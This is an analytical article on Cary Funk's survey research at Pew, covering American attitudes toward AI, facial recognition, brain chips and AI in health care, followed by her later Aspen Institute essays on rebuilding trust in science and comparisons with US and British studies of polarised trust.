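| Robotic exoskeletons for manual workers | 33% | 24% | 43% |
| Driverless passenger vehicles | 26% | 44% | 30% |
| Brain chips for faster, more accurate thinking | 13% | 56% | 31% |

The sixth use was gene editing for babies, about which 39% were unsure.

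The answers on facial recognition are the best argument for asking about specific uses. More people favoured than opposed its use by police, but 57% opposed letting social media sites use it to identify people in photos automatically, with 19% in favour. For employers using it to track attendance, 48% were opposed and 30% in favour. A single question about facial recognition would have hidden these differences. The six uses in the table are not a random sample of what AI can do, so averaging them would not give the public's view of AI, and Pew itself cautioned that they did not cover the full range of opinion.

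"Good idea" was also not a strong endorsement. Most respondents (57%) expected crime to stay about the same if police used facial recognition widely, and 66% thought police would use it to monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods much more often than others. People who had heard a lot about driverless cars were more likely to favour them than people who had heard nothing, but those who had heard a lot about police use of facial recognition were less likely to favour it.

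Two of the enhancements had also been in the 2016 survey. Views on gene editing had not changed, with 48% wanting it for their own baby and 49% not wanting it. Brain chips had become less popular. The share who would not want one rose from 66% to 78%, and the share who thought they crossed a line rose from 51% to 63%. Some of that rise may come from a change in how the chip was described. In 2016 it gave a much improved ability to concentrate and process information, while in 2021 it let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Respondents in 2016 had disliked enhancements more when the effects were stronger, so a more powerful chip should have put more people off even if nobody had changed their mind.

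### Higher standards, but who should set them?

For the four technologies still in development, Pew asked whether testing should meet existing safety standards or higher ones. Large majorities chose higher standards: 87% for driverless cars, 83% for brain chips, 80% for gene editing and 72% for exoskeletons. Pew did not mention delays or higher prices in the question, which made higher standards easier to choose.

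Republicans and Democrats disagreed, however, about government regulation of these technologies. Most Republicans worried more that it would go too far, while most Democrats worried more that it would not go far enough, counting independents with the party they lean towards. On exoskeletons, 67% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats were more worried about too much regulation. These answers are consistent if many Republicans want stricter tests but don't trust government to run them. Majorities of the public thought that federal agencies, the developers and the people who use the technologies should each have at least a minor part in setting standards.

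Seven in ten also said they would find driverless cars more acceptable if the cars carried a label, and 67% said the same if the cars had to travel in their own lanes. About six in ten would find brain chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off.

### Concerned or excited about AI

The most influential question in the 2021 survey asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022), the first chapter of the report, gives the results. The question was not about any of the six vignettes. Pew repeated it in later surveys, and Colleen McClain and Eugenie Park (2026) published the results to date in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

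| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Only the first reading comes from a report Funk wrote. Brian Kennedy, Tyson and Emily Saks reported the second, Tyson and Emma Kikuchi the third, McClain and colleagues the fourth, and Kennedy, Eileen Yam and colleagues the fifth.

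Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before the second survey, so most people had not yet tried a chatbot or read much about one when that survey was taken. The spread of chatbots is the obvious explanation for the 14-point jump that followed, although six polls cannot separate its effect from that of everything else that happened that year. Since then the share more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52%, despite three years of rapid progress in AI, and differences that small may be sampling error.

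The middle answer, "equally concerned and excited," is harder to interpret. People with strong mixed feelings might choose it, but so might people who have hardly thought about AI, since neither of the other two answers fits them. Some of its ten-point drop in 2023 could be due to people forming an opinion for the first time.

The meaning of the question has also shifted. In 2021 Pew described AI as computer programs designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. Few people then had used a program that could write an essay or hold a conversation. The rise in concern may therefore be a reaction to a different kind of AI more than a change in opinion about the earlier kind.

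### What worried people, and which people

In 2021 Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited about AI, or more excited than concerned, to give their main reason in their own words. Among the more concerned, 19% mentioned lost jobs, 16% privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 12% the loss of human connection and qualities. AI becoming too powerful and deliberate misuse were each mentioned by 8%. Since the more concerned were 37% of adults, about 3% of the public volunteered that AI might become too powerful. These answers measure what came to mind first, a year before ChatGPT, and not how many people would have agreed that AI could escape human control if Pew had suggested it. In a separate question, only 9% were excited about AI making important life decisions for people.

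Jobs have remained a leading worry, especially among the young. Stan reported in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) that, in June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 noted in *美国年轻人对AI态度大转弯* (2026) that this was the first majority in that age group. Since 2024, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years had risen from 61% to 73% among adults under 30 and from 64% to 71% among all adults.

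Young adults' lead of three points over the general public is too small to show that they are now the most worried, but there is stronger evidence that they are no longer the more relaxed group. In 2021, 63% of them were concerned about AI making important life decisions, compared with 82% of people aged 65 and over. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that by June 2026 young adults were the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally.

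### AI in the doctor's office

In February 2023 Tyson, Giancarlo Pasquini, Alison Spencer and Funk published *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI in Their Own Health Care*, based on Pew's survey of 11,004 adults in December 2022. Thirty-nine percent said they would be comfortable. Respondents were more evenly divided on how AI would affect patients' health outcomes: 38% expected better outcomes, 33% worse ones and 27% not much difference.

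Opinion again depended on the specific use. While 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, 79% would not want to use an AI chatbot for mental health support. Wording also matters, because people find the idea of a program that can make a diagnosis more attractive than the idea of a doctor who relies on one. A year earlier, 40% of respondents had been excited about AI that could diagnose medical problems and 35% had been concerned.

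In October 2026 Pew reported that 60% of adults were uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. Discomfort was the same as in 2022 and comfort was nine points lower, but the drop may reflect a change in the answer options. The two answers covered 99% of respondents in 2022 and only 90% in 2026, as one would expect if the later survey added a "not sure" option. The moral questions of 2016 showed that people use such an option when they have it. Among those who took a side, discomfort rose from 61% to 67%, but that is a real increase only if the undecided would have split in the same proportions as everyone else. If most of them would otherwise have said they were comfortable, opinion may not have changed.

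## After Pew: the Aspen Institute and Funk's writing on trust in science

Funk left Pew between 9 August and 25 October 2023, about three years before it asked again about AI in health care in 2026. On 9 August she was still director and was listed first on the research team for Pew Research Center's *Why Some Americans Do Not See Urgency on Climate Change*. On 25 October, Tyson and Kennedy (2023) thanked her as the former director in the *Acknowledgments* to another climate report.

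Pew took several months to replace Funk. Alec Tyson, the associate director, led the team that produced Pew Research Center's *How Americans View Weight-Loss Drugs and Their Potential Impact on Obesity* in February 2024. Pew Research Center's staff page *Eileen Yam* (2024) dates from 1 May, and Tyson and Kennedy's *Acknowledgments* (2024) to an energy report listed Yam as director on 27 June. Yam came from public health, with a doctorate from Johns Hopkins and two decades of research in more than 20 countries.

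Funk had joined the Aspen Institute by the spring of 2024 as senior advisor for public engagement with science. She works in its Science & Society Program, which began in 2019 and brings scientists together with policymakers, businesses and community groups. In her profile, the institute describes her work only as "a range of special projects". The program still listed her on its team page, *Science & Society*, in 2026.

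Pew takes no policy positions, but Funk's new job let her publish her own views on what people should do. In the autumn of 2024 she signed two essays giving such views in Nautilus, a science magazine. Aspen and Nautilus reprinted both that November in a collection, *Science at the Ballot Box*. She also signed its editors' note, along with the programme's director Aaron Mertz, its associate director Jylana Sheats, and Corey Powell of Nautilus. They wrote that the institute was neutral about the coming presidential election, but not about the value of scientific research.

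### What divides people over science

Funk's first essay, *What's at Stake for Science in the U.S. Presidential Election*, appeared on 20 September 2024. She argues that Americans' attitudes to science and to politics, once easy to treat separately, have become intertwined. Her main evidence is that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in scientists rose from 18% in January 2019 to 38% in October 2023.

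Funk thinks this could affect how the country is governed, because sceptical voters might support plans to replace career civil servants with political appointees. In her view, the Supreme Court had already weakened government scientists that year by ending the rule that courts defer to a federal agency's interpretation of the law. She also expects the divide to last, because the one over climate policy goes back to the 1970s and such divides tend to widen unless people work to close them. But climate is a single case, and it comes to mind partly because people never stopped arguing about it.

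Views of science also divide by education. In 2023, 79% of adults with a postgraduate degree said science's effect on society was mostly positive, compared with 42% of those with a high school education or less. Voters with postgraduate degrees split about evenly between the parties in 1988, but by 2016 they favoured the Democrat by more than 20 points. Funk fears that people without degrees will decide that science is not for "people like me". This is the closest she comes to explaining distrust, and it is plausible, but the percentages don't test it. Education and party now overlap so much that simple comparisons can't separate their effects, and graduates also disagree along party lines.

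Her argument about Hispanic Americans is weaker. The share of Hispanic adults who called science's effect mostly positive fell from 66% in 2019 to 49% in 2023, and Funk took this as a reason to study what shapes Hispanic views in particular. But the figure for all adults fell nearly as much over the same period, by 16 points, so the same causes seem to have affected other adults too.

She has better evidence that many Hispanic people feel out of place in science. In a 2021 study she led with Mark Hugo Lopez at Pew, only 26% of Hispanic adults thought scientists were very welcoming to Hispanic people in their profession, and 29% thought they were not too welcoming or not welcoming at all. Half said seeing more high-achieving Hispanic people in science and technology would help a lot to attract students.

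Funk is more hopeful about young people. In a 2024 survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, 73% of adults aged 18 to 27 had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in science. The survey included nobody over 27, so it can't show whether young people trust science more than older adults do. General trust in science also doesn't extend to every technology, since adults under 30 have become especially wary of AI.

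In this essay, Funk advises starting from goals that both parties share. When she and her Pew colleagues interviewed people who felt little urgency about climate change, many still wanted clean water and room for wildlife. Majorities of both parties called the cost of health care a very big problem. Her third example is AI. Concern about it had risen sharply in 2023, which she read as a sign of "a widely shared belief in holding human agency over scientific and technological developments". This is an interpretation, since the survey question didn't mention control, but it is consistent with Pew's earlier finding that people would prefer a brain chip they could switch off. The essay has little else on AI, which is the subject of Sheats's article in the same collection.

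Funk adds that members of Congress who attract co-sponsors from the other party get more of their bills passed. This may be partly because uncontroversial bills attract both parties. She wants civic organisations to present science as a way to tell useful policies from useless ones, not as "a prod for dictating policy". That fits her 2015 comparison of scientists and the public, in which several of the widest gaps were over policy.

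### Her advice to scientists

Funk and Sheats published *How to Rebuild Trust in Science* (2024) in Nautilus on 21 October. The essay drew on a discussion Aspen held that spring among eleven people, including Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist, and Dorothy Oliver, who owns a general store in Panola, Alabama. The Aspen Institute's *Tactics for Trust* (2024) summarises the discussion without attributing opinions to individuals, so the essay is the better guide to what Funk thinks, though she wrote it with Sheats.

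They define trust as broad agreement that research provides valuable evidence relevant to society's needs. Pew measures something slightly different when it asks whether scientists act in the public's best interests.

They argue that distrust can kill, and cite an estimate that at least 232,000 Americans died in the first 15 months of the pandemic because they were not vaccinated. The dates must be wrong, since there was no vaccine for most of that time, but the general point stands.

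In the essay, Funk and Sheats argue that many people find science irrelevant or even opposed to their needs. They say that telling such people to "trust science" has little effect, so scientists have to build relationships first. They organise their advice around three principles.

The first is to involve local leaders. They have watched organisations plan events for the general public and end up talking mostly to themselves. A Stanford University programme pays local nonprofits to spend nine months doing research alongside its academics. One project asked residents of East Palo Alto, a low-income city nearby, about the dangers they faced from extreme weather, and then held information sessions. Afterwards, 8 in 10 homeowners who answered an English-language survey said they had improved their roofs. Brittney Doyle, who runs health programmes in San Francisco, recommends spending at least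 90 days just getting to know people before starting a programme.

Scientists should also know their community. Sheats learned this when she designed text messages about healthy eating for older Black residents of New Orleans. Although she is Black herself, she did not know that macaroni cheese there is usually made with spaghetti, and a local advisory board corrected her before she filmed a recipe.

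The last principle is to improve the information people receive, often by making it entertaining. Hip Hop Public Health has produced more than 200 songs and videos on subjects such as strokes and vaccines, which have been streamed over 500 million times. Cranky Uncle, a cartoon game, teaches players to recognise misinformation.

This is thin evidence for an essay by a pollster. None of the examples includes measurements of trust before and after the programme, or a comparison with similar people it did not reach. Some of the homeowners in East Palo Alto might have repaired their roofs anyway, and streams measure attention rather than trust. CareMessage, which sends text messages to patients, reported a 50% success rate at bringing people with diabetes back into care after a gap, but it is hard to say what the messages achieved without knowing how many would have returned unprompted. Random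 assignment, which Funk's team used well on the evolution question, would help here. Aspen could offer a programme to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar towns and ask the same trust question in all of them.

*Tactics for Trust* gives some support to the idea that facts alone are not enough. One participant's organisation had surveyed paediatricians in its country and received more than 1,000 responses. The doctors tended to feel unprepared for parents who were hesitant about vaccines, and they lacked training in psychology or social work rather than medical knowledge. The summary also acknowledges that many of its tactics take a lot of time and staff.

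A bigger difficulty is that the two essays don't fit together well. In September Funk described a steep loss of confidence among Republicans, but the programmes she and Sheats praised in October mostly serve low-income, Black or Puerto Rican communities, and none is aimed at conservatives. There are good reasons to start with people who have poor access to health care, but these examples can't show that the method works where confidence has fallen most.

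### Propaganda as an explanation

Some writers think advice to scientists does not address the cause of distrust. Dan Vergano argued this in *The Real Reason People Don't Trust in Science*, published in Scientific American on 6 January 2025, after a new Pew survey found confidence in scientists still below its pre-pandemic level. He attributed the distrust to a four-year propaganda campaign by Donald Trump's allies to blame scientists for his administration's handling of COVID-19. Vergano traced the campaign from a July 2020 newspaper column, in which the Trump adviser Peter Navarro attacked the government scientist Anthony Fauci, to hostile congressional hearings in June 2024.

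His evidence is that confidence fell from 85% to 66% among Republicans between April 2020 and late 2024 and hardly changed among people outside that campaign's audience. Both the timing and the party fit his explanation. Funk also thinks that controversy over the government's pandemic response divided people, although she doesn't say who was to blame. If Vergano is right, friendlier scientists would have made little difference to the decline, and introducing scientists to their neighbours for 90 days would do little to counter a national media campaign.

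But the same figures fit other explanations. Republicans also tended to dislike school closures, mask rules and vaccine mandates, and might have blamed scientists for them without any encouragement. To support his argument, Vergano would need to compare Republicans who followed the attacks on Fauci with those who did not, and the Pew results he cites don't separate the two groups.

Funk's Hispanic figures are also difficult to explain by a change among Republican voters alone. Before 2020, Hispanic voters preferred Democratic candidates by about two to one. If only the Republican third had soured on science, positive views in that third would have had to fall by about 50 points to produce the 17-point drop overall. That is hard to believe, even allowing for sampling error and for some Hispanic voters changing party. The question was about science's effect on society, not confidence in scientists,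 so the two trends could differ. Still, the loss of goodwill towards science probably extended beyond Republican voters.

Doubts about scientists' values are also much older than the pandemic. In Funk's first Virginia survey, in 2001, most Americans already thought that research neglected moral values. Scientific American's *The Public Distrusts Scientists' Morals, Not Their Science*, another response to the 2024 Pew survey, treats moral distrust as the central problem. Propaganda may have worked partly because many people already had these doubts. In that case, Vergano could be right about what set off the recent decline, and Funk could still be right that scientists need to show whose interests they serve.

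### Whose side scientists are on

British evidence bears more directly on that idea. In *Trust in scientists*, Duffy, Cohen and Morini (2026) reported a study by the Policy Institute at King's College London and the charity Sense about Science. They found that trust depends less on whether people think scientists are expert than on whether they feel scientists are "on the side of people like them". Funk had expressed a very similar worry two years earlier, that some Americans see science as not for "people like me".

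Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reported that the polling company YouGov surveyed 4,262 UK adults for the study. YouGov surveys people who have signed up to take part, so this was not a probability sample like Pew's, although the company adjusts its samples to match the population. Overall trust was high, with 63% giving scientists at least seven out of ten and only 5% giving three or less.

According to Times Higher Education's *Reform UK voters feel scientists are not 'on their side'* (2026), 71% of Green supporters felt scientists were on their side, compared with 60% of Labour supporters, 50% of Conservatives and 32% of those who back Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. The gap was wider for climate scientists, with 84% of Greens and 19% of Reform supporters reporting high trust in them. So a partisan divide over scientists can exist without an American campaign against Fauci, though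 one survey can't show whether the British divide is growing or what caused it.

It also can't show that feeling scientists are on one's side produces trust, although King's College London titled its announcement *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026). The two attitudes are nearly the same. Anyone who trusts scientists will probably say scientists are on the side of people like them, and Pew's question about acting in the public's best interests comes close to measuring both at once. Some of the connection would appear even if people had come to trust scientists because of their expertise.

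The British survey is more informative about which scientists people trust. High trust fell from 63% for scientists in general to 54% for climate scientists, 42% for those working in government and 34% for those in private companies. The Pew figures in Funk's essays mostly treat scientists as a single group, so they rarely show such differences. Glenn Branch, an audience member, raised this problem at *How Did Science Become So Polarizing?*, an online panel that Funk joined in late May 2025, hosted by *Issues in Science and Technology*. He doubted that Americans have one coherent attitude to the scientific community, given that most can't name a living scientist, and he asked for more concrete survey questions, which Funk's own work on facial recognition had shown to be useful.

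The King's findings support Funk's advice to show people that research serves them, but suggest it will be harder to follow than her examples imply. Half of Reform supporters saw scientists as conspiring with politicians and businesses, compared with 27% of the public. A local health project run with a city government, like those Funk and Sheats admired in San Francisco, could confirm that suspicion. A recipe with the right pasta can show respect for local custom, but it does little to persuade someone whose objection is political. For such people, the choice of local partner probably matters most, and a church or a shopkeeper may be more effective than a public health department.
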